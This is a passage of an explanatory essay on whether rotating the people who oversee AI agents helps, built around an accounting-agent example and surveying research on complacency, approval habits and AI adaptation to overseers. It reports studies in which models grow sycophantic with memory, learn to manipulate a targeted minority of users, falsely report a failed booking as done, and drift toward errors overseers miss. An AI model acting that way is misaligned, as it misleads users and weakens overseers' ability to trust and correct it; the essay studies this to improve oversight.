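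Meersch and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in the HandiCAP trial by randomly assigning about 1,800 patients at 12 German hospitals either to a handover or to one anaesthetist throughout. Within 30 days, 30% of the patients with a handover and 33% of those without had died, been readmitted or had serious complications. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 7 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to about 2 points more. Handovers are therefore unlikely to cause as much harm as Jones and colleagues estimated, at least in hospitals like these.

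The trial deserves more weight than the observational studies because random assignment keeps long and difficult operations from being concentrated in one group. It also gives reason for caution about the benefits of familiar surgical pairs, since those studies relied on similar statistical adjustments. But it doesn't show that handovers are harmless everywhere. An anaesthetist can read the patient's pulse, blood pressure and drug doses from monitors and charts, so much of what a successor needs is already on record. A farmer's loan is harder to hand over because less of what the successor needs is recorded.

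### A newcomer at Three Mile Island

A newcomer can help a great deal when the people in charge have settled on a wrong explanation. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and the reactor began losing cooling water. The control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. The pipe beyond it was unusually hot, which should have warned them, but they knew that valves there had been leaking before the accident and were used to high readings.

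Brian Mehler, a supervisor for the next shift, arrived about two hours later. He looked at the readings, suspected that the valve was open, and had a backup valve closed at 6:22 a.m., which stopped the leak. By then it was too late to prevent severe damage to the reactor core. Mehler may not deserve all the credit, because a representative of the reactor's manufacturer, who also hadn't spent the night in that control room, asked about the same backup valve in a phone call at around that time.

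Mehler had the same instruments as the night shift but knew less about what had happened. The operators had a harmless explanation for their most useful warning, based on their experience of the plant. This is one famous case, though, and people don't write histories about newcomers who check the instruments and notice nothing.

### What an AI's overseer can pass on

An accountant who has overseen the accounting agent from January to June can leave a successor a record of every entry the agent drafted, every correction, the agent's own notes, and who approved what. Few loan officers or anaesthetists could hand over records as complete. If a wrong entry from March comes to light in August, the firm can see who approved it.

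Expecting a successor should therefore make the accountant more candid about past approvals, provided the successor is likely to check them. Suppose the accountant realises in June that they approved a bad entry in March. If the penalty for owning up is 1 and the penalty for being found out is c, owning up is better when the chance of being found out is greater than 1/c. In Argentina c was between 2 and 5, so that chance would have to be greater than a threshold between 20% and 50%. A successor who rechecked a random tenth of the old entries would have at most a 10% chance of finding the bad one, which is too low. A successor who concentrated on the doubtful entries might reach the threshold. If the firm doesn't penalise people for approving bad entries, the accountant has no reason to worry about a successor.

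Care is harder to verify than approval. A log can record that the accountant opened a supporting file and approved the entry forty seconds later, but not whether they thought about it. Care in working on the agent itself is also hard to verify. An accountant who leaves at the end of June has little reason to spend an afternoon in mid-June improving the agent's instructions for foreign invoices, because their successor will get the benefit. If the agent then makes mistakes in August, the first accountant can blame the second's checking, and the second can blame the instructions. The two Indian loan officers were in much the same position.

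A feel for one agent's habits is also hard to hand over. After six months, the accountant may sense that the agent's explanations get longer when it is guessing, or that its reconciliations look too tidy when a source file is missing. The accountant may be right without being able to say how they know, and may never think to mention it. A successor would have to learn these habits from scratch and would probably miss some errors in the meantime.

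A firm that has kept a copy of the agent's memory can give the agent the same task again, whereas a bank can't repeat a loan officer's conversation with a farmer. The accountant could therefore test the hunch by removing a source file from ten old reconciliations and seeing whether the tidy answers appear. If they do, the accountant can pass on the finding with examples that any successor can use. Otherwise, the successor needn't inherit an unfounded belief. Testing takes time and only works for habits that someone has managed to put into words. The finding may also no longer hold once the developer replaces the underlying model.

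A thorough handover also has a drawback, as the hot pipe at Three Mile Island suggests. Suppose the accountant leaves a note that the small mismatch on the euro account is always a rounding difference. The note saves the successor an hour every month, but one month the mismatch has a different cause. Without the note, the successor might have asked about the mismatch and found that cause. If the agent learned the same explanation from the accountant, it will repeat it, and the successor may take that as confirmation.

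## What happens to people who watch the same automated system for months?

An accountant who keeps overseeing the same accounting agent knows its habits, which a successor would have to learn. But it takes months to learn where a system goes wrong, and because it mostly works correctly during that time, people tend to check it less. If the accountant stops opening the files behind payroll entries, it is hard for an observer to tell whether they have learned that the agent rarely gets payroll wrong or are just bored.

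Checking less is complacency only if it goes further than the risk warrants. Suppose an accountant reviews payroll entries made by an automated system. A wrong entry costs the firm $200, and checking one takes $2 of the accountant's time, so checking is worthwhile as long as more than 1 entry in 100 is wrong. An accountant who stops checking when the error rate is 1 in 500 is using what they have learned about the system, while one who stops at 1 in 50 is complacent. However, the accountant can estimate the error rate only from entries they check, so once they stop, they won't notice if it rises.

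### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn an AI's pattern of errors. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that did the job properly but earned them nothing. Workers couldn't tell from the objects which were defective, so they could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

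If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting its answer pays off on average when:

4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before eventually realising that colour was irrelevant. This worker made most of their mistakes before about round 45. Workers generally did worse when Marvin's errors followed a more complicated rule or when the objects had more features.

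Random errors were harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted a rule and never wrong about the others, workers still improved with practice. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, workers chose correctly only about half the time and barely improved.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. With a 15% error rate, accepting Marvin's answer earns an average of only 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents when Marvin is never wrong, so some workers may have understood the pattern and still preferred the safe button. However, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't really trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

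The accounting agent's errors are probably most like those in the hardest version of the game, with many on foreign invoices and a few almost anywhere. The accountant also gets much worse feedback than Marvin's workers, who found out after every choice whether they had been right. An accountant who approves a wrong entry usually hears nothing about it. Because accountants learn mainly from the errors they catch, their idea of where the agent fails may partly reflect where they have been looking.

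Newer experiments also tend to be short and to give a lot of feedback. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), 240 people made ten decisions in each of three areas: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and then reported how strongly they expected it to be right in future. This can show how beliefs change over a few minutes, but an overseer might see that many outputs in one morning.

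*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined how people respond to an AI after it makes what looks to them like an obvious mistake. The study counted cases in which someone was at least 90% sure of an answer, the AI contradicted them, and they hardly changed their mind. People moved their estimate on the next task after 10.7% of these cases, compared with 22.0% of others. But after adjusting for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the raw difference seems to come from who disagrees with the AI and when, so catching one blatant error may do little to make an overseer more careful with the next output.

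Interviews give a better idea of what people learn over a longer time. In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents every day (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). One said that having a sense of what the agent usually gets right and wrong helped them plan its work. Others had learned to treat an unusually long run as a warning that the agent might be doing things they hadn't asked for. The interviews didn't test whether these beliefs were correct. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

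Some of the most useful knowledge is about the work rather than the agent. In the fruit fly laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher started by plotting the movements of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if one line didn't rise as the other fell, something had already gone wrong. Anyone who knows how flies walk can check any agent's work this way.

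Other errors are easier to find if the overseer knows something about how the agent works. The lab used one programming language that numbers video frames from zero and another that numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a frame while the plot still looks plausible. An overseer who had seen an agent do this would know to look for it.

### When the system changes

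Knowledge of an agent's errors becomes less useful when the developer replaces the model. Bansal and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which a more accurate model sometimes made the human and the AI perform worse together, because it made new errors where people had learned to trust the AI. They therefore recommend measuring a new model's backward compatibility, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

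In the earlier example, the accountant caught 30 of the agent's 40 errors. Suppose 30 of the errors were on foreign invoices, which the accountant checks closely, and 10 were elsewhere. An update then cuts the total to 30 but doubles the errors elsewhere, and the accountant keeps checking the same way.

| | Errors on foreign invoices | Caught (90%) | Errors elsewhere | Caught (30%) | Errors missed |
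|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the update** | 30 | 27 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| **After the update** | 10 | 9 | 20 | 6 | 15 |

The agent makes a quarter fewer errors, but the number that get past the accountant rises by half. The old version got 960 of the 1,000 entries right, and the new one might get 950 of those right, so the update's backward compatibility could still be about 99%, which would reassure most firms.

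According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the joint performance of a person and an AI can drop substantially after an update, but it gradually returns to its previous level as people revise their understanding of the system. The paper also warns that people may defer to the new version because they assume it must be better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI even after an update had made it worse.

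For a while after an update, a long-serving overseer may therefore be no better than a newcomer, and could be worse. The newcomer doesn't know where to look, but the long-serving overseer may skip payroll for reasons that are out of date.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiments on complacency in 1993. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine and sometimes missed a fault. People caught far fewer of these misses when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but only if they had other tasks to do. Constant reliability apparently led busy people to look elsewhere. The experiments lasted hours, not months, so they can't show what happens once someone is used to a system.

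Studies of drivers cover a longer period. Partial automation steers the car and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, gave volunteers cars with such systems for about a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

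*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compares the first and last two weeks of a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist. In two groups of ten drivers, distraction and hands-free driving with the system on became more likely in the second half. The third group, of nine drivers, was highly distracted from the beginning. That group was distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The groups used different versions of the software, but the researchers couldn't say whether that explained the difference.

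The IIHS also studied 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month and had never used partial automation before. Abhirup Roy reported for Reuters that they covered over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. The drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. A nudge cleared the warning, but it doesn't show that the driver had looked at the road. Similarly, an AI agent's developer can't tell from a click on "approve" whether the overseer reviewed the action.

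These trials are among the few studies that show how people change over weeks with one system. But the groups were small, and each driver kept the same type of car throughout. The researchers measured distraction, not missed hazards. A driver who looks away on an empty motorway may be taking little risk, though these systems struggle with many common road features.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but didn't identify her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

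The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and lacking adequate safeguards against complacency. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes and had looked at her phone throughout the trip, so her inattention must have developed before that drive, whether on earlier drives or elsewhere.

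### How users of AI agents change with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which first reported this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both interpret it as a change in how people supervise, not a sign that they have stopped supervising.

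That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user has caught something. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user either had enough help already or wanted to take the next step alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

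The increase in automatic approval is ambiguous too. Claude Code required manual approval by default when Anthropic collected the data, so some users may have taken time to change a setting they never liked. Users who distrusted the agent were also probably more likely to stop using the product, which removed them from the figures. And some decline in supervision is reasonable if the agent improves. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

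Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that directly measured how often users catch dangerous commands. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with the agent and, at some point in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

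The decline may be less steep than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with people who saw it late. If testers who clicked without reading got through more requests, they would pull down the later figure. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to justify a new default that replaces most requests for approval with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

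Even so, this is the best available measurement of how overseers' attention to an AI agent changes, and it suggests that a fresh overseer has only a modest advantage. If changing overseers restored the attention people have early in a session, the catch rate would rise from 5% to 17%, and about five in six dangerous commands would still get through. A short break might also restore it. The experiment covered only single sessions, so it doesn't show whether people recover overnight or get steadily worse over months.

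How closely people review also seems to depend on what they are reviewing. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Rejecting a plan may reflect taste more than an error, and most individual actions are harmless, but people who approve one command after another evidently do engage with a plan. In August, a new default took effect for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and many users no longer see most of the individual requests. Older data on how people approve actions may therefore not describe how they supervise agents now.

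The developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had largely given up watching agents work. They gave agents small tasks and reviewed the results, often taking shortcuts such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. How carefully they checked depended on the job. One developer read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

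Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some of this is sensible, but they also described checking less without noticing it at the time. An overseer who doesn't notice their attention has slipped can't decide to correct it, and asking them how carefully they check won't reveal the problem.

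Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for overseers who review faster and faster while approving as much as before. For the accounting agent, though, this could mean either that the accountant has become complacent or that they have learned which entries are safe. The researchers also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output, which distinguishes the two better. An accountant who has learned well should still catch errors planted where the agent often fails, while a complacent one will miss them even there. Errors planted in payroll would show what the accountant misses by taking shortcuts.

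### Losing the skill to check

An overseer can be fully attentive and still miss an error because they no longer know the work well enough. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents similarly degrades the abilities that oversight requires.

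Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, gives the example of Air France Flight 447. When its autopilot cut out at high altitude in 2009, the pilots had to fly by hand, and they stalled the plane and misread their instruments. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* imagines a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and asks when that lawyer would lose the ability to notice a missing clause.

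The evidence from people who oversee AI agents is weaker than the argument that they lose skills. In *Looks Fine to Me*, one participant said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI wrote all their code. Hallsworth quotes an Anthropic employee who worried less about losing skills in general than about becoming unable to supervise AI safely. Both accounts are credible, but neither person took a skills test before and after working with AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links AI use to weaker critical thinking and lost skills in several fields. They present no new data, and some of the studies they cite measure things quite unlike oversight, such as brain activity while people write essays with AI.

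They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. That is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it doesn't show how quickly skills fade or whether a little practice would preserve them.

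Fatigue is a separate problem, and rest may cure it. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. He points out that overseers can suffer from having too much to check or too little to do, and that these problems need almost opposite remedies. An accountant overseeing a dozen agents may need fewer, while one who approves flawless entries all day may need more demanding work.

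Moving the accountant from one AI agent to another would not restore lost skills, because they would still not be preparing any accounts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, or having them do the same task sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The second kind of rotation would give the accountant practice. For example, they could prepare one month-end close in six without AI and still oversee the same agent for the other five.

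### One instance or AI in general?

Rotation refreshes an overseer's attention only if their complacency is tied to a particular instance. Suppose a new accountant checks an AI agent's entries. They look closely at 90% of the wrong ones and recognise the error in 60% of those, so they catch 54%. After six months, they look closely at only 60% of the wrong entries but recognise the error in 90% of those, so they still catch 54%. If the firm then moves them to another agent, their catch rate depends on how much of their inattention and their skill at recognising errors carries over.

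| Catch rate with the new agent | Attention recovers | Attention stays low |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge carries over** | 81% | 54% |
| **Knowledge is lost** | 54% | 36% |

The numbers are invented, but across their range the same policy could be very good or very bad. If attention stays low and knowledge is lost, the firm has given up six months of experience and gained nothing.

Knowledge and complacency probably tend to carry over together. Two instances of one model make many of the same mistakes, apart from those that come from their separate notes, so most of what the accountant has learned about one should apply to the other. But the accountant also has good reason to trust the second instance about as much as the first. With a different model, their knowledge would be less useful, but they might be more alert. They would reach the 81% in the table only if they checked the new agent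 as carefully as an unfamiliar one while still knowing its weaknesses.

Restaurant inspectors in Florida found more violations in restaurants they hadn't visited before, but they found fewer in all restaurants as they gained experience. However, inspectors had more to remind them that they were somewhere new than overseers of AI agents do, because restaurants look different from each other, while two copies of an agent can look identical on the screen.

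The little evidence there is about automation suggests that much of the trust extends beyond one instance. Claude Code users grant more autonomy over hundreds of sessions, although each session starts a new conversation. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code also grew smoothly from late 2025 into January 2026, even as Anthropic released new models. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' research kept trusting an AI after it got worse. The operator in Tempe was inattentive from the start of her trip.

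None of this is conclusive. A user who switches on automatic approval may keep the setting for months without thinking about it, so the data may reflect an old decision rather than growing trust. Claude Code's notes carry over between sessions, so users may also feel that they are working with the same agent. Users in Zhang and colleagues' research still saw the updated AI as the same product, so they had less reason to be wary of it than of an unfamiliar one.

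No published experiment appears to have kept some people with one AI instance for months, moved others between instances, and counted the errors each group missed. Such an experiment would need planted errors, because the instances' own error rates would change. It would also need to move some people to another instance of the same model and others to a different model. Another group would have to take a few days off and return to the same instance, to show whether a new instance or the break itself had restored people's attention.

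## Does an AI with memory adapt to the person who oversees it?

An accounting agent may change to suit the accountant who oversees it while the accountant is getting used to the agent. Targeted adaptation is a change in an agent's behaviour that fits what one particular overseer checks or likes. Florida's restaurants showed little sign of adapting to a known inspector, but an agent with memory has far more chances than a restaurant does to learn what its overseer wants.

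Much of this adaptation is harmless, and some of it is why firms want agents with memory. If the accountant likes short explanations, the agent should learn to write them. Adaptation weakens oversight if the agent stops objecting to the accountant's mistakes, or if its remaining errors end up mostly where the accountant doesn't look.

### Four ways an AI can adapt

Stored memory is the most visible way an AI can adapt to its overseer. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a tool that lets people check an agent's emails and plans in a web browser before the agent acts on them. When a reviewer edits or deletes something and gives a reason, the tool records the change and the reason in a file that the agent uses in later runs. If a reviewer keeps deleting caveats as unnecessary, the agent will probably include fewer of them in later drafts and omit some that matter.

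A model can also adapt to a person within a single conversation, by responding to how they write and what they seem to believe. This doesn't require memory, so it can happen on an overseer's first day.

A developer could also train a separate version of a model on one user's feedback. This still seems uncommon in office products, but users might like it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred answers from models trained on user preference data to those from models that only had information about the user in their instructions.

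A model trained on feedback from many users can learn to treat different kinds of people differently. It might flatter an accountant it has never dealt with, because the accountant writes like the users who rewarded flattery during training.

### When the AI remembers what its user believes

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of real conversation history in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students in the US asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, making about 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

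Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student based on that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
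| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the profiles' contents. It is also unclear how much the models were adapting to individuals. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to its sycophancy. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 9 points, after reading unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student. Some models may become more agreeable as text accumulates, whoever they are talking to.

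In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these effects better. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written in the voice of an invented person and designed to draw out agreement, and measured how often the models went along with a claim they should have corrected or qualified. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the invented person raised this rate for all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly lowered the rate.

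The 7-point figure is an average over artificial messages, so it doesn't measure how often an agent in an office would give in to its overseer. But it is probably a better guide to the typical size of the effect than the 45 points for Gemini, since it covers more models and far more questions.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recalling Too Well* that a model was more likely to adopt a user's mistaken view when it had notes from a past conversation than when it had the full record, even though the record holds more of the user's opinions. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a model a question on which that misconception would lead to a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one on 5.7% of moral questions when it had the whole conversation, and on 41.2% when it had notes extracted from that conversation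 by Mem0, a commercial memory system. The increase on science questions was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The main cause seems to be that memory systems tend to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's reply. Suppose the accountant insists in February that client dinners count as travel, and the agent objects. If the agent's notes record only the accountant's view, the agent may file dinners under travel in June without any sign that it once disagreed.

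*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with factual questions. Putting a user's mistaken memory in front of a question lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56% to 40%, the largest drop among the three models tested.

An agent that defers in this way is a poor source of warnings for its overseer. But these experiments tested how models respond to a user's beliefs, not whether an agent is less careful with work its overseer doesn't check.

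### What an AI can tell from one conversation

Even after its memory is cleared, an agent can pick up clues about its overseer from how they write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that signs of a user's race, gender or age in their writing consistently changed models' answers to questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. For example, models were more likely to answer older people's factual questions in ways that fitted a conservative outlook. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which three models answered less accurately after reading certain short biographies of the user, which varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. Two overseers could therefore get different information from the same agent.

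Models can also infer quite a lot about someone's opinions. When Jain and colleagues asked GPT 4.1 Mini to guess the students' political views from their conversations, 71% of the students rated its description as at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. When a model had inferred a student's views well, its explanations of government policy moved closer to those views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

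How a person asks may affect an AI's answers more than anything it has stored about them. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models with no profile agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose author seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, but only 14% of those whose author seemed open to it. That 20-point gap is nearly three times the average effect of a matching profile. An accountant who writes "this looks fine, just confirm" is therefore probably inviting a worse answer than one who asks what could be wrong with the reconciliation. Replacing a brusque overseer with a curious one could improve an agent's answers even if nothing else changed.

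### Learning to mislead only some people

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how a model can learn to treat people differently through training alone. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even by 2024 standards, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Most users gave good ratings for sound advice, but a few gave them for encouraging the urges.

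Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background information. It encouraged those users and gave the others proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish this model from the original, because they didn't contain the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

Another of their settings looks more like ordinary oversight. The model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error, which users couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Rotating users wouldn't have helped, because none of them could see the tool's output, but someone who could see it would have caught the lie immediately.

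These experiments are two years old and used feedback from language models playing users. They show that targeting can arise without anyone intending it, but not how often it happens in current products. Williams and colleagues argue that a few real users probably give such feedback, and that a few are enough for targeting to arise.

Real users seem to favour agreeable AI to some extent. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated their satisfaction with a standard AI at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for a version that aimed to be objective. They also trusted the objective version less, but they found it less respectful too, so they may have disliked its tone more than its honesty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among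 the highest-scoring answers.

The ratings developers have published suggest this pressure is fairly weak. In one of the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which is when an AI should agree.

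AI graders can create the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions emphasised the opposite values. They had chosen values that seemed likely to increase such agreement, so ordinary instructions might have a smaller effect.

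### Whether knowing someone makes an AI more persuasive

An agent that knew its overseer well might be better at talking them into approving something, but most of the evidence suggests that personal information adds little to an AI's persuasiveness. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with almost 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Fitting the arguments to a person's demographics or initial opinion had only a small effect. An earlier version of the paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%.

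The most striking figure on the other side is Salvi and colleagues' finding, cited in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. However, their experiment compared GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters without it, so the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating an AI instead of a person.

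Smaller studies have had mixed results, according to a review of the field in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals personalised for someone other than the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones. If the same is true of agents, an agent that has learned how to address its previous overseer may be less persuasive with the next.

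Most persuasion experiments involve a single conversation, but Akbulut and colleagues followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly gave each person's chatbot notes from earlier sessions, survey information about the person, or neither. In a task after the last session, the AI suggested uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People whose chatbot had the session notes accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the other participants did. They may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis.

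People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, and rated it more competent and useful. Memory didn't speed this up. This suggests that wiping the accounting agent's notes wouldn't stop the accountant from feeling closer to it over time.

This evidence counts against the fear that an agent will learn to charm its overseer, at least within a week. It is less relevant to ordinary review. An agent with six months of someone's corrections has much more information about that person than a chatbot that knows their age and politics. The agent also doesn't have to change the overseer's mind to get a bad entry approved if it's the kind of entry the overseer doesn't notice.

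### Errors that fit the overseer without any intent

An agent can come to make the kinds of errors its overseer tends to miss, even if it knows nothing about the overseer and isn't trying to deceive them. Suppose the agent's workpapers contain both calculation errors and unsupported claims, such as a note, with no evidence, that travel costs rose because of a trade fair. The accountant who oversees it catches 90% of the calculation errors but only 20% of the unsupported claims.

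In the first quarter, the agent makes 100 calculation errors and 100 unsupported claims. The accountant catches 90 of the calculation errors and 20 of the unsupported claims, or 55% of all the flaws. Of the 90 flaws the accountant misses, 80 (89%) are unsupported claims.

Now suppose the agent models new work on approved work. It stops making the mistakes the accountant corrected and repeats the ones the accountant missed. In the second quarter, the accountant catches 9 of the 10 calculation errors and 16 of the 80 unsupported claims, or 25 of the 90 mistakes (28%). A colleague with the opposite strengths would catch 2 of the calculation errors and 72 of the unsupported claims, or 74 of the 90 (82%).

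Copying last quarter's files is enough to produce this result. Each quarter, the accountant misses 80% of the unsupported claims but only 10% of the calculation errors, so the ratio of unsupported claims to calculation errors grows eightfold. After two quarters it is 64 to 1, and the accountant catches 21% of all flaws. That rate can't fall below 20%, the share the accountant catches when every flaw is an unsupported claim.

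The accountant may still be letting fewer flaws through than before. In the first quarter 90 got past, and in the second 65 did, because the agent now makes less than half as many. The firm is better off as long as the agent makes fewer than about 125 flaws in total. If it took on more work and made 200, in the same proportions as in the second quarter, 144 would get through.

In this example, a new accountant helps only if they notice different things. One with the same strengths would also catch 28%, even with fresh attention. People with the same training in the same firm may well share blind spots, so rotating them could achieve very little.

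These numbers are invented. A real agent may fail to learn from a correction, or may make new kinds of mistakes when its work changes. But the example still shows why a fall in the accountant's catch rate is not by itself evidence that the agent is hiding anything.

### Adaptation that improves oversight

The same ability to adapt can make an overseer better at the job. If the accountant tends to miss unsupported claims, the agent could learn to put the source document next to each claim. If this had raised the catch rate for such claims from 20% to 60%, the accountant would have caught 150 of the 200 flaws in the first quarter instead of 110.

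A developer can't teach an assistant all of a particular person's preferences in advance. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from many simulated users how people's preferences vary, for example over timing and how much the assistant should do on its own. It still had to learn some of each person's preferences directly from that person.

An AI with memory can also pick up its overseer's knowledge. In the experiments by Bensal and colleagues, when the user held a correct belief, models that had first answered wrongly changed to the right answer on 72 to 87% of the moral questions and about 40% of the science questions. An agent that readily picks up its accountant's mistakes will also pick up their expertise, so the benefit of its memory depends heavily on how often the accountant is right.

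Clearer explanations also carry some risk. An overseer who asks for confident, readable summaries may get unsupported claims that are harder to doubt. It is safer for an agent to learn to show its evidence than to sound convincing, but the accountant might rate both equally highly.

### Changing the person, the memory or the model

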